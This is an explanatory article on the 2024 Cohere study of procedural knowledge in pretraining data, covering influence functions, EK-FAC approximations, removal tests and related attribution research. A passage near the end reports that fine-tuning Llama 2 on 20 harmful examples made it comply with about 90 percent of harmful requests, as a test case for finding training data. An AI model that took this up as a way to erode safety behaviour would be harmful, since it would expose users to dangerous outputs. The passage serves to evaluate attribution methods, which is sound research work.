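# The 2024 Cohere study of procedural knowledge in pretraining data, and how to judge it from outside

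## What the study claimed and what a reader needs to know to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that typically mixes web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and computer code. Such models can solve many mathematical problems, but researchers disagree about how. A model might reproduce answers it stored from the corpus, or it might have learned a method from the many texts that use it and apply that method to new numbers.

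Ruis, Mozes and colleagues addressed this question in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv on 19 November 2024 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2025. The ten authors came from Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, and from University College London and the University of Toronto. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Cohere had trained both on the same text.

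The authors estimated which pieces of the pretraining text had most influenced the models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones. The influential text often contained the answers to the factual questions, but rarely to the mathematical ones. For those, it was more likely to demonstrate a procedure, such as a formula or a few lines of code for finding the slope of a line. The authors concluded that the models' approach to reasoning was "unlike retrieval, and more like a generalisable strategy" that draws on procedural knowledge, meaning information about how to obtain a kind of result.

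The math problems were easy: two-step arithmetic on small numbers, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations with one unknown. The researchers picked problems that the two models could mostly solve, so the conclusion is about how those models handle routine exercises.

### Recalling an answer or working it out

One question in the study is which mountain is the tallest in the world and how tall it is. A model without a search tool can answer only if its parameters store Everest's name and its height of 29,029 feet from training, because it can't work out the height by reasoning. Another question is what (7 - 4) * 7 equals, and a model could reach 21 in two ways. It could have stored "7 - 4 = 3" and "3 * 7 = 21" as separate facts, like Everest's height, and combine them. Or it could have learned how subtraction and multiplication work.

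A model might write the same answer, steps included, whether it recalled the answer or applied a procedure it had learned. The two require different training text. Recall works only if the text covers every case the model will meet, whereas a model can learn a procedure from enough varied demonstrations and apply it to cases the text doesn't cover.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is a prominent advocate of the recall view. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) described what the models do as "universal approximate retrieval". On his account, a language model rebuilds a probable completion word by word, mixing pieces of what it has read, and unlike a database it cannot guarantee an exact copy. His evidence came from planning puzzles. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 percent of problems in Blocks World, a standard test that involves stacking blocks. When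 his group disguised the names of the actions and objects without changing the logic of the puzzles, GPT-4's performance collapsed, while conventional planning software had no trouble. Kambhampati took this as a sign that GPT-4 had been relying on remembered text.

In a blog post accompanying their paper, Ruis and colleagues give a narrower version of the hypothesis, that when a model reasons, it retrieves the answers to the intermediate steps from what it stored in training. Laura Ruis, the first author, wrote that she expected to find something like this when she began the project, and that the result surprised her.

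Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval allows for a good deal of mixing and matching, so a model that imitates a worked example with different numbers might still count as retrieving. Evidence that the models do not depend on stored answers is therefore strong evidence against the narrow hypothesis that they retrieve those answers, but much weaker evidence against his broader one.

### Why test scores do not settle the matter

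To test whether a student or a program has learned a method, examiners usually set questions it has not seen. Machine learning researchers traditionally kept training and test examples apart for this reason. They can no longer be sure of doing so when the training corpus is drawn from much of the web, because it may already contain the test questions or close equivalents, a problem known as contamination. Kambhampati compares it to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear the question had to work out an answer, but most who answer it well today have studied lists of interview questions.

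Deleting exact copies of the test questions does not solve the problem, because reworded copies remain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that match a test problem in substance but not in wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76 percent of a set of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No standard filtering method that they tried removed more than about 6.5 percent of the reworded duplicates.

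They also trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored near chance there, so the comparison is weak. Such a gain fits neither plain recall nor a general reasoning skill, which is a reason to suspect that there are possibilities between "stored answers" and "a learned method".

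Reading a model's answers closely does not reveal much about how it produced them. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) pointed out that any output could have a range of explanations, from memorisation to creative problem solving. They proposed looking at the training data behind the output, and made the necessary calculations feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues adopted their method, and Juhan Bae is an author of both papers.

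### Documents, queries and influence

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the text. After "The tallest mountain in the world is Mount", for example, the adjustment favours "Everest". Fine-tuning is a later round of training on selected material, such as a request to solve an equation paired with a good reply. The models in the study had been through both stages, but the researchers examined only the pretraining data because, they reasoned, fine-tuning mainly enhances abilities a model already has. The results therefore leave out anything the models may have learned about arithmetic from fine-tuning examples.

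In this study, a document is a 512-token piece of pretraining text. It can start partway through a page, and one of the influential documents opens in the middle of a slope calculation. A query is a question plus the model's own completion, such as "(7 - 4) * 7" followed by the working that the 7B model produced. The query includes the completion because the authors wanted to explain why the model was likely to write that particular text, whether or not it was correct.

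Training data attribution means estimating which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard that the most prominent methods aim for, which is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. If removing a page about Everest made a model less likely to write "29,029 feet", the page was partly responsible for the answer. Retraining a large model once per document would be too expensive, so researchers use influence functions, formulas that estimate the change without retraining.

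These formulas use gradients, which are lists with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes. If raising a parameter by 0.001 raises the error by 0.002, its entry in the list is 2. Loosely speaking, a document has a positive influence on a query when training on the document would shift the parameters in a way that also makes the completion more probable.

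A long completion gives a document more to influence than a short one, so the authors divide the document's estimated effect on the completion's log-probability by the completion's information content, measured in nats. The result is the document's influence score. A completion to which the model gives probability *p* carries -ln *p* nats, so one with a probability of one in a hundred carries about 4.6. If a document raised the log-probability of a 10-nat completion by 0.5, its score would be 0.05. This puts a one-line answer about Everest and several lines of arithmetic on a common scale.

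The authors compare questions using the Pearson correlation, which measures on a scale from -1 to 1 how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. If three documents score 1, 2 and 3 for one question and 10, 20 and 30 for another, the correlation is 1. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, it is close to 0.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the 7B model recalls "7 - 4 = 3" the way it recalls the height of Everest. Documents that state this equation should then rank near the top for the query (7 - 4) * 7, and each should have a large influence because the model depends on those particular documents. They should have little influence on (12 - 5) * 2, which requires different facts.

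If the model has learned a procedure, the most influential documents should show how to do that kind of calculation, but not necessarily with the same numbers. The same documents should influence the answers to many arithmetic questions, and each should have only a small influence because other demonstrations can teach the same procedure. The factual queries provide a comparison. A model has to recall the height of Everest, so the documents behind that answer show what influence looks like when a model relies on recall.

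The prediction about the size of influence is the shakiest. A sum as common as "7 - 4 = 3" probably occurs many times in a large corpus. If one copy were removed, the model could still learn the sum from the others, so every single copy could look unimportant even if the model were reciting. Sindlinger and colleagues list this tendency to miss the effect of groups of examples as a known weakness of removing one example at a time. Overlap between questions is also open to doubt, because two questions could share influential documents just because they have the same layout. Checking whether the answers appear in the top documents tests the narrow hypothesis more directly, provided that the search would find them if they were there.

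### The five findings

Ruis and colleagues report five findings:

1. A document's influence on one mathematical question tends to go with its influence on other questions of the same type, whereas factual questions mostly show no such relationship.
2. Per nat, individual documents influence the mathematical completions less on average than the factual ones, and the amount varies less from question to question.
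3. The answers to factual questions appear fairly often in the most influential documents, and the answers to mathematical questions almost never do.
4. The documents that most influence the mathematical completions often contain similar step-by-step work, or set out a solution as a formula or as code.
5. Wikipedia and trivia are prominent among the influential sources for factual questions, while mathematical text, scientific papers, code and the question-and-answer network StackExchange are prominent for the mathematical ones.

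The first four point in the direction we would expect if the model had learned procedures. But the procedures appear to be narrow. In the blog post, Ruis and colleagues say they found no evidence of transfer between types of problem, for example from documents about linear equations to questions about slopes.

### Why the private corpus matters

The third finding is largely a claim that answers are absent, which is hard to check when only the data's owner can search it. A simple search for "7 - 4 = 3", a step in the running example, would miss "Seven take away four leaves three", and it might also miss the same answer in a subtraction table or a worksheet in Portuguese. Spiesberger and colleagues could search for such rewordings because the Olmo 3 data is public, and a sceptic can repeat their search with a different definition of a match. For the Command R models, an outsider has only the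 questions, the completions and a selection of documents released by the Cohere researchers, and must trust the researchers' sampling and reading for the rest.

Because the corpus is private, outsiders also cannot run a more decisive experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier work on pretraining data, including that of Ruis and colleagues, did not verify that high-scoring examples have the properties relevant to the behaviour. A document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the query. Ruis and colleagues did read many of their top documents, and could see that some of them explain how to calculate a slope. But reading cannot establish that the explanation caused the high score, rather than the notation or layout around it. Testing this would require training one model with such documents and another without them. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for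 grammatical patterns and facts in much smaller models, but only Cohere has the text needed to do it for the Command R models.

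## How five million documents were scored for influence

Ruis and colleagues chose 100 queries for each of the two models, drew 5 million documents from the pretraining corpus, and computed an influence score for every query-document pair, a total of one billion scores. Most steps involved a shortcut, and some of the shortcuts are directly relevant to the comparison between facts and mathematics.

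### Choosing the questions

Each model received 40 factual queries, 40 that called for mathematical reasoning and 20 controls. The reasoning queries included 20 two-step arithmetic questions for the 7B model and 20 linear equations for the 35B model. Both models also received the same 20 slope questions, to allow a direct comparison. The mathematical prompts ended with "Think step-by-step".

Ruis and colleagues selected the mathematical tasks by testing the models on sets of 100 questions and keeping the types of question on which a model got at least 80 percent right. They had to restrict the numbers to reach that level. According to their blog post, the arithmetic questions use numbers from 0 to 20 and have only positive answers. The questions on slopes and linear equations use numbers from 0 to 100. Slopes can be negative, but the solution to an equation is always positive, and no question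 has a fraction as its answer.

The unknown in the equations is always *x* because the 35B model scored below 80 percent with other letters, such as *y* or *z*. A general procedure for solving linear equations works with any letter, so the model had learned a limited version of it at best.

The 80 percent rule applies to types of question, so some completions still contain faulty working. For the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), the 7B model reaches the correct slope of -1, but only after adding an unnecessary multiplication by -1 and getting it wrong. The scores estimate which documents made this whole text probable, including the incorrect step.

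The researchers built the factual set differently, with 20 questions that each model answers correctly and 20 that it gets wrong, because they also wanted to study failures of recall. The mathematical set has few wrong answers, so any difference between the two full sets may partly reflect how often the model was wrong. Sixteen of the 40 factual questions are the same for both models.

The control queries, ten factual and ten mathematical for each model, look like the other queries but include the answer in the question. One states that the tallest mountain on the planet Zog is Wirtu, at 29,029 feet, and then asks for the name and height of the planet's largest mountain. Another reads, "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" If a pattern in the scores came only from words such as "slope", or from the instruction to think step by step, it should show up in the controls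 too.

The controls match the questions better than they match the completions. When asked how many children are on a bus with 21 children, the 7B model replies with one short sentence, whereas a typical slope completion has several lines of formulas. This difference matters because the scores measure influence on the completion. The controls can rule out an effect of the question's wording, but they are a weaker test of whether the layout of the working matters.

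### Drawing the documents

Scoring a single query against the whole corpus would have required a gradient for every document, which takes about as much computing as pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues estimated that this would cost millions of dollars for the models of 2023. Ruis and colleagues instead sampled 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They went through the training data in the order the models had seen it and drew six examples at random from each batch, the group of examples a model processes between parameter updates.

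The sample should resemble the corpus in its mix of sources and its spread over the training run. The researchers kept the documents to 512 tokens because longer ones usually cover several topics, which makes it hard to tell why they are influential.

Preselecting documents that look relevant would have taken less compute. Grosse and colleagues tried this with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. They kept the top 10,000 sequences for each query, but warned that the filter hides cases in which a model generalises from text that shares few words with the query. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) preselect by similarity of meaning. A filter based on shared words would have biased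 a study of answers versus procedures, since it favours documents that contain the same numbers as the question, and an unfiltered sample avoids this.

The sample of 5 million documents may leave out the most influential ones. Grosse and colleagues estimated that for most of their queries, scanning about 5 million unfiltered sequences would find at least ten as influential as the top ten from the filtered set. They scanned at least 10 million to be thorough. Their estimate came from other models and other questions, so it only roughly supports the choice of 5 million here. Ruis and colleagues discuss the possibility that they missed rare but important documents.

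### Deriving the formula

Training searches for parameters, written θ, that make the average loss over all *N* training examples as small as possible. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. Suppose that one document gets a little extra weight, ε. Setting ε to 1/*N* amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to -1/*N* removes the document. At the best parameters the total loss is flat, so its gradient is zero:

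∇*J*(θ) + ε*g*(θ) = 0

Here ∇*J* is the gradient of the average loss and *g* is the gradient of the loss on this one document. If ε changes, θ has to shift to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast:

*H*(dθ/dε) + *g* = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = -*H*⁻¹*g*

*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The rest of the training data constrains the parameters more in directions where the loss curves steeply, so one document can move them far less there than in nearly flat directions. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for this difference.

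The researchers want to know what happens to the log-probability of a completion. They get this by multiplying the shift in the parameters by the query gradient *q*, which gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each parameter:

influence = -*q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

The raised T means multiplying each entry of *q* by the matching entry of *H*⁻¹*g* and adding the products. The minus sign is there because *g* points towards higher loss on the document, and training on the document moves the parameters the other way.

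The formula works only for quantities that change smoothly with the model's parameters. Accuracy does not, because an answer is either right or wrong, so the study uses log-probability instead. It supports this substitution with experiments that removed data and retrained the model.

A small example shows where the formula is accurate and where it isn't. A model with one parameter, θ, has to fit the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on a number *x* is (θ - *x*)², the best θ is the mean, 3. How does the best θ change if we remove the 6?

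- The gradient of the loss on 6 is 2(3 - 6) = -6.
- The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so *H*⁻¹ is 1/2.
- The formula gives dθ/dε = -(1/2)(-6) = 3.
- Removal means ε = -1/3, so the predicted change is -1, from 3 to 2.

The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula predicts the right direction but only two-thirds of the change, because it uses the curvature with all three numbers present. Removing the 6 also removes a third of the curvature, so θ moves further than the formula predicts.

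We can add a query by measuring how well the model predicts the number 5, using -(5 - θ)². At θ = 3 the measure is -4 and its gradient is 4. Multiplying the gradient by the predicted shift of -1 gives a predicted drop of 4, to -8. At the true value of θ, 1.5, the measure is -12.25. The second error comes from treating the measure's curve as a straight line.

With millions of examples, removing one barely changes the curvature, and the first error nearly disappears for a simple average. Language models violate the formula's assumptions in other ways.

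### What the formula means for a language model

The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training has found it. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, call these assumptions unrealistic for neural networks. Many settings may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

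Grosse and colleagues therefore reinterpret the formula by starting from the finished model and considering what happens if one document gets some extra weight. The parameters can move, but there is a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for moving far from their present values. Influence functions approximate the result, which is called the proximal Bregman response function. So a score estimates the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, which can differ from the effect of a whole training run without the document.

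Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of parameters that carry out a computation together. This is a problem for a study of procedural knowledge. Suppose the 7B model developed its circuit for subtraction early in training, and the documents responsible no longer make much difference to the finished model. Those documents would get low scores even though training on them produced the circuit.

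The scores also ignore when the model saw a document during training. Ruis and colleagues sampled evenly from the whole training run, but they computed every document gradient on the final base model, so identical documents from the first and last batches would receive the same score. Bae and colleagues developed a method called SOURCE that accounts for timing by dividing training into segments and using saved copies of the model from each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also recommends methods of this type for models that have not converged. With the six saved copies that Bae and colleagues used, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as ordinary influence functions, and the largest model in their experiments had 120 million parameters.

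### Making the formula affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters that means about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces this table with something much smaller. As Grosse and colleagues describe it, the method works as follows:

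1. Run the model on training text, draw next tokens at random from its own predictions, and compute the gradient for those tokens. Averaging the products of the gradient's entries over many documents gives the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to *H* that never has negative curvature.
2. Ignore interactions between different layers of the model. The huge table then breaks up into one block per layer.
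3. Split each block into two small tables. The gradient for a single weight is the product of the activity coming into the layer and an error signal at its output. If the two are statistically independent, one table for the inputs and one for the outputs are enough. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a block with a trillion entries, but the two small tables have only a million entries each.
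4. Find the directions, called eigenvectors, along which these tables simply stretch or shrink a gradient. Then measure the curvature along each direction from actual gradients, because the independence assumption in step 3 gets those amounts wrong. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. Add a constant, the damping, to every measured curvature, and divide the gradient by the result, one direction at a time.

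Damping keeps nearly flat directions from dominating. Without it, a curvature close to zero would turn a tiny gradient into a very large shift. Grosse and colleagues set the damping constant for each layer to 0.1 times the layer's average curvature, and Ruis and colleagues also report a damping factor of 0.1. Under this rule, the method magnifies a completely flat direction only 11 times as much as one of average curvature. Bae and colleagues show that damping roughly imitates the effect of limited training, in which the parameters do not fully settle along flat directions. The right amount would then depend on the learning rate and the number of training steps, so 0.1 is a convention, not a measured property of the Command R models.

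Ruis and colleagues estimated the curvature for both models from the same 100,000 documents, drawn in the same way as the 5 million. Even compressed, the description takes around 70 billion numbers for the 7B model and 320 billion for the 35B. To make step 4 manageable, they cut the tables into blocks along the diagonal and set everything outside the blocks to zero. They used two blocks for the 7B model and four for the 35B, so the approximation was cruder for the larger model.

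The program saves a lot of work by first dividing by the curvature once per query, since *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹ is the same for every document. It can then compute each document's gradient once and multiply it with all the stored query gradients.

Storing the query gradients is difficult because each one is as large as all the model's feed-forward layers together. Ruis and colleagues instead stored a low-rank approximation, which describes a large table by a few rows and columns. At rank 32, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 needs 64,000 numbers instead of a million. Grosse and colleagues found that this rank caused a negligible error in their 52-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues used a faster, randomised method to find the approximation. Memory still limited them to about 80 queries, which is why the sets of questions are so small.

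### From raw influence to a ranking

Finally, the authors divide each raw score by the information content of the completion in nats. The log-probability of a 10-nat completion can rise by at most 10, which would make the completion certain. A score of 1 would then mean that a single document accounted for the whole completion, insofar as the straight-line approximation holds.

Dividing by the answer's information content affects only some of the findings. Every document's score for a given query is divided by the same number, so the division doesn't change the ranking of documents or the correlation between any two queries. It does heavily affect comparisons of the size of influence between factual and mathematical queries, because the same rise in log-probability counts ten times as much for a 2-nat answer as for a 20-nat one. This is sensible if influence should grow in proportion to information,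 but that is an assumption about how to compare unlike texts.

Before reading the top documents, the researchers also divided each document's score by the size of its gradient and ranked the documents again. This method had reduced noise in earlier work. It lowers the ranking of documents with very large gradients, which can score highly for many unrelated queries. The rankings used to select documents for reading therefore differ somewhat from the raw scores used in the statistical comparisons.

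### Attention and fine-tuning

The Command R models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In the arithmetic example, attention could carry the final 7 in "(7 - 4) * 7" from the question into the second line of the working. The influence scores count only changes to the feed-forward parameters and treat attention as fixed. However, the researchers write in an appendix that they "do look at the dense layers used within" attention, so it is not entirely clear which parameters they included.

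Grosse and colleagues also scored only the feed-forward parameters, for simplicity. They argued that most of the parameters are feed-forward and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there. This justifies the choice better for the factual queries than for the mathematical ones. If a model recalls facts mainly through its feed-forward parameters but calculates partly through attention, the scores will miss more of the influence on calculations. Individual documents would then look less important for mathematics than they are, which would match the second finding. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge the connection and leave it to future work.

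The Cohere study left out attention weights but could have included them, since Bao and colleagues applied EK-FAC to attention weights as well as feed-forward ones. They found that the feed-forward parameters contributed proportionally more to the scores, but their main benchmark tested fact tracing, so the result may not carry over to arithmetic.

Fine-tuning causes a different problem. The formula assumes that the curvature, the document gradients and the query gradients all describe the same model. Ruis and colleagues took the first two from the pretrained base models, but took the query gradients from the fine-tuned models because those are much better at following instructions. Grosse and colleagues had also studied answers written by a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed all the gradients on pretrained models. They therefore described their scores as showing how a response became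 part of the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant preferred it to another.

Mixing the two models requires an assumption about how fine-tuning affects what the model learned in pretraining. Bae and colleagues derive the fraction of a pretraining document's effect on the parameters that remains after later training. In a given direction, this fraction is exp(-ηKσ), where η is the learning rate of the later stage, K is its number of steps and σ is the curvature of its loss. About 90 percent of the effect remains if ηKσ is 0.1, but only about 5 percent if it is 3. Ruis and colleagues, citing this work, in effect assume that all of it remains. That is reasonable for short, gentle fine-tuning, but less so for directions that fine-tuning changed a lot.

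Bao and colleagues derived a formula that includes the curvature of the fine-tuning stage. On their fact-tracing benchmark, it outperformed Grosse and colleagues' single-stage method, which is some evidence that this curvature matters. Bao and colleagues did not test the mixture that Ruis and colleagues used.

Leaving out the fine-tuning examples can also lead the method to credit the wrong source. Many of the 7B model's arithmetic completions begin with "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". The model could well have picked up this style from example solutions during fine-tuning, but the method can attribute such a sentence only to pretraining documents.

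### Checking the approximations

To measure how much their additional shortcuts changed the scores, Ruis and colleagues used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. It was small enough for them to run EK-FAC without compressing the query gradients or cutting the tables into blocks. They fine-tuned the model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and scored 4,656 training documents for each of 32 queries. Then they added the shortcuts and calculated how closely the new scores followed those from the full method.

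| Shortcuts in use | Average correlation with the full method |
|---|---|
| Low-rank query gradients, standard algorithm | 0.96 |
| Low-rank query gradients, faster algorithm | 0.96 |
| Faster algorithm and two blocks, as for the 7B model | 0.95 |
| Faster algorithm and four blocks, as for the 35B model | 0.93 |

The losses are small and unlikely to create a strong pattern across millions of documents where none exists. The check is weaker evidence about the top of the rankings, where the researchers looked for answers and procedures. They read or searched up to 500 documents per query, or 0.01 percent of the sample, and the same share of the check's 4,656 documents is less than one document. Even with a correlation of 0.93 over a whole list, the order of the first few entries can change considerably. The check also used encyclopedia text and a model less than a fiftieth the size of the smaller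 Command R.

The "full method" in this comparison is itself an approximation. Ruis and colleagues list seven approximations in their appendix, and the GPT-2 check tests only two of them, the low-rank gradients and the blocks. It does not test the straight-line estimate, the independence of layers, the independence of inputs and error signals, the estimation of curvature from a sample, or the assumption about fine-tuning. A separate comparison with public code shows that they implemented the method correctly, but not that the method is accurate.

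For most of the rest, the authors rely on Grosse and colleagues, who compared EK-FAC with direct estimates of the nudge to a finished model. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC did about as well as an older, much slower method, and better than multiplying the two gradients without correcting for curvature. Grosse and colleagues did not examine how closely such a nudge matches the effects of real training.

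## Testing whether the scores track what training data does

An influence score predicts how a model would change if it were retrained without one document in the corpus. Researchers can test such predictions with counterfactual retraining, in which they remove documents in groups. They score a training set small enough to train on repeatedly, remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and measure how much worse it does on the queries. For comparison, they also retrain after removing the same number of examples at random, since a model usually gets worse with less data whichever examples are removed. If removing the high-scoring examples does more damage, the group contained text that mattered, though not every example in it necessarily did.

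### The removal tests in the Cohere study

Ruis and colleagues ran this test on three datasets. Each time they fine-tuned a pretrained model, computed the influence of every fine-tuning example on 50 validation examples, and removed the top *k*. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining examples, five times with the data in different orders. They did the same after removing *k* random examples, and after removing the top *k* according to TracIn, which multiplies the document and query gradients without correcting for curvature. The comparison with TracIn matters because EK-FAC's complexity comes from its curvature correction.

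In the first test, GPT-2 learned to predict the Wikipedia text in WikiText-2. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 22 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 22 equally likely tokens, so higher is worse. The other two tests used a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy. DROP consists of questions about a passage, some of which require counting, addition or subtraction, and RACE of multiple-choice reading questions from examinations. These are the results for the largest removals:

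| Test | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The WikiText-2 result is the clearest. Removing examples chosen by influence functions raised perplexity by 0.90 more than removing random examples did, compared with 0.30 for TracIn, and the spread between runs was only about 0.05. Removing 50 examples chosen by influence functions raised perplexity to 22.49, slightly higher than removing 300 chosen by TracIn did.

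Ruis and colleagues also ran this test in reverse. Their appendix describes this both as removing the examples with the most negative scores and as keeping those with the most positive ones. The second description fits the results better, because with random selection, perplexity falls from 27.40 to 24.85 as *k* goes from 50 to 300, as we would expect if *k* is the number of examples the model trains on. On this reading, training on the 300 examples with the most positive influence scores lowered perplexity to 23.32, compared with 23.94 for TracIn's top 300.

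On DROP, the fall from 0.57 to 0.38 is large, at nine or ten of the 50 questions. The gap between influence functions and TracIn is only two or three questions, about the same as the spread between runs. When the researchers removed 1,000 examples, removing those chosen by TracIn did slightly more damage. So the test supports using gradients to find important examples but is weak evidence for the curvature correction. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the correction matters less here because they trained for only one pass over the data.

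RACE gives the weakest support. The difference between 0.81 and 0.74 is significant only at the 10 percent level, although the differences at 1,500 and 2,000 removals are significant at the 5 percent level. The results varied a lot between runs, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

All three tests removed fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues did not remove any pretraining documents or pretrain any model again. They describe doing this for a 7B model, even on a subset of the pretraining data, as an interesting but extremely expensive next step.

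The tests were also easier than the main study in other ways. The researchers could score every example in the fine-tuning set, and they removed up to a quarter of it. They computed all the gradients on one fine-tuned model, so the tests do not cover the mixture of base and fine-tuned gradients used in the main study. The answers were short, a single token for RACE, whereas the arithmetic and slope completions in the main study run to several lines. The model may also have been different, since it is labelled "Cohere Command 2 (7B)" in the captions and the main study used Command R.

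### Ranking all the examples is harder

Removal tests check only the top of a ranking, whereas the linear datamodeling score tests all of it. To compute this score, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, uses 100 subsets of WikiText-2, each with half of the text. Researchers then add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset to predict how well the model trained on it will do on a query.

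Suppose four examples have scores of 5, 2, 1 and -1. The first and third add up to 6, and the second and fourth add up to 1, so a model trained on the first pair should do better than one trained on the second. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results for different subsets, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the predictions put all the subsets in the right order, and around 0 if they are no better than guessing.

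Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText 400 times to compare four methods:

| Method | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC, which works back through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE, which uses a few saved copies of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, which uses only the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar, which uses the final model and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

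MAGIC's near-perfect score means that the results were almost entirely predictable, so random variation in training can't explain EK-FAC's 0.26. The assumption that the effects of individual examples add up can't explain it either, because MAGIC's predictions also rely on it. The more likely problem is that EK-FAC uses only the finished model. To use MAGIC, though, the Cohere researchers would have had to repeat the whole pretraining run and save its intermediate states.

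The clearest removal test in the Cohere study also used GPT-2 on WikiText. EK-FAC can evidently identify a group of examples that matters and still predict the effect of a random half of the data poorly. The prediction for a random half sums thousands of small scores, and their errors probably outweigh the few large scores. Both kinds of accuracy matter here because Ruis and colleagues read the top-ranked documents and calculated correlations over all 5 million.

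Different attribution methods also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Methods that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words, mostly produced unrelated rankings. Even gradient methods with a curvature correction had, on average, a negligible rank correlation with those without one.

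Schoenegger and Roth nonetheless found that one gradient method's scores could often predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, and they conclude that a low rank correlation does not rule out using one method in place of another. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranks the documents in exact reverse order also passes. High pairwise agreement with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two rankings match in some cases and are reversed in others, which would be a poor basis for substituting one method for the other.

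### Looking for text that is known to matter

Another way to test an attribution method is to see whether it finds the source of a behaviour when that source is already known. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7B models on 230 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones. One of the models, Llama 2, then complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests, compared with less than 1 percent after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible for the change.

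Two influence-function methods and a gradient-only method mostly failed to find the source, identifying a harmful example as the most influential in at most 7 percent of cases for Llama 2 and 21 percent for Mistral. The simpler method of comparing the models' internal states succeeded in at least 96 percent. Li and colleagues blame the failures on errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

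Li and colleagues' result does not transfer directly to the Cohere scores, because neither of their two influence-function methods was EK-FAC and they trained only a small set of added parameters. On simple arithmetic with written steps, the same methods matched 94 to 99 percent of the queries to a training example with the same type of calculation. However, if problems of one type share a layout, a score that responded only to layout would also pass this test.

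Sindlinger and colleagues applied the known-source approach to pretraining. They chose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, removed the sentences that contained it from the training text, and trained one model on the full text and another on the rest. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences plausibly made the difference. They then scored millions of sentences with three methods and measured precision at 10, the share of the ten top-scoring sentences for each query that came from the removed set.

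Their most consistent method was K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. The correction made little difference in their experiments. The table gives the results for the largest model, which had 356 million parameters and trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern | Accuracy with and without the sentences | Queries kept | Precision at 10, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% and 91% | 69 | 86% |
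| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% and 54% | 33 | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% and 45% | 191 | 50% |
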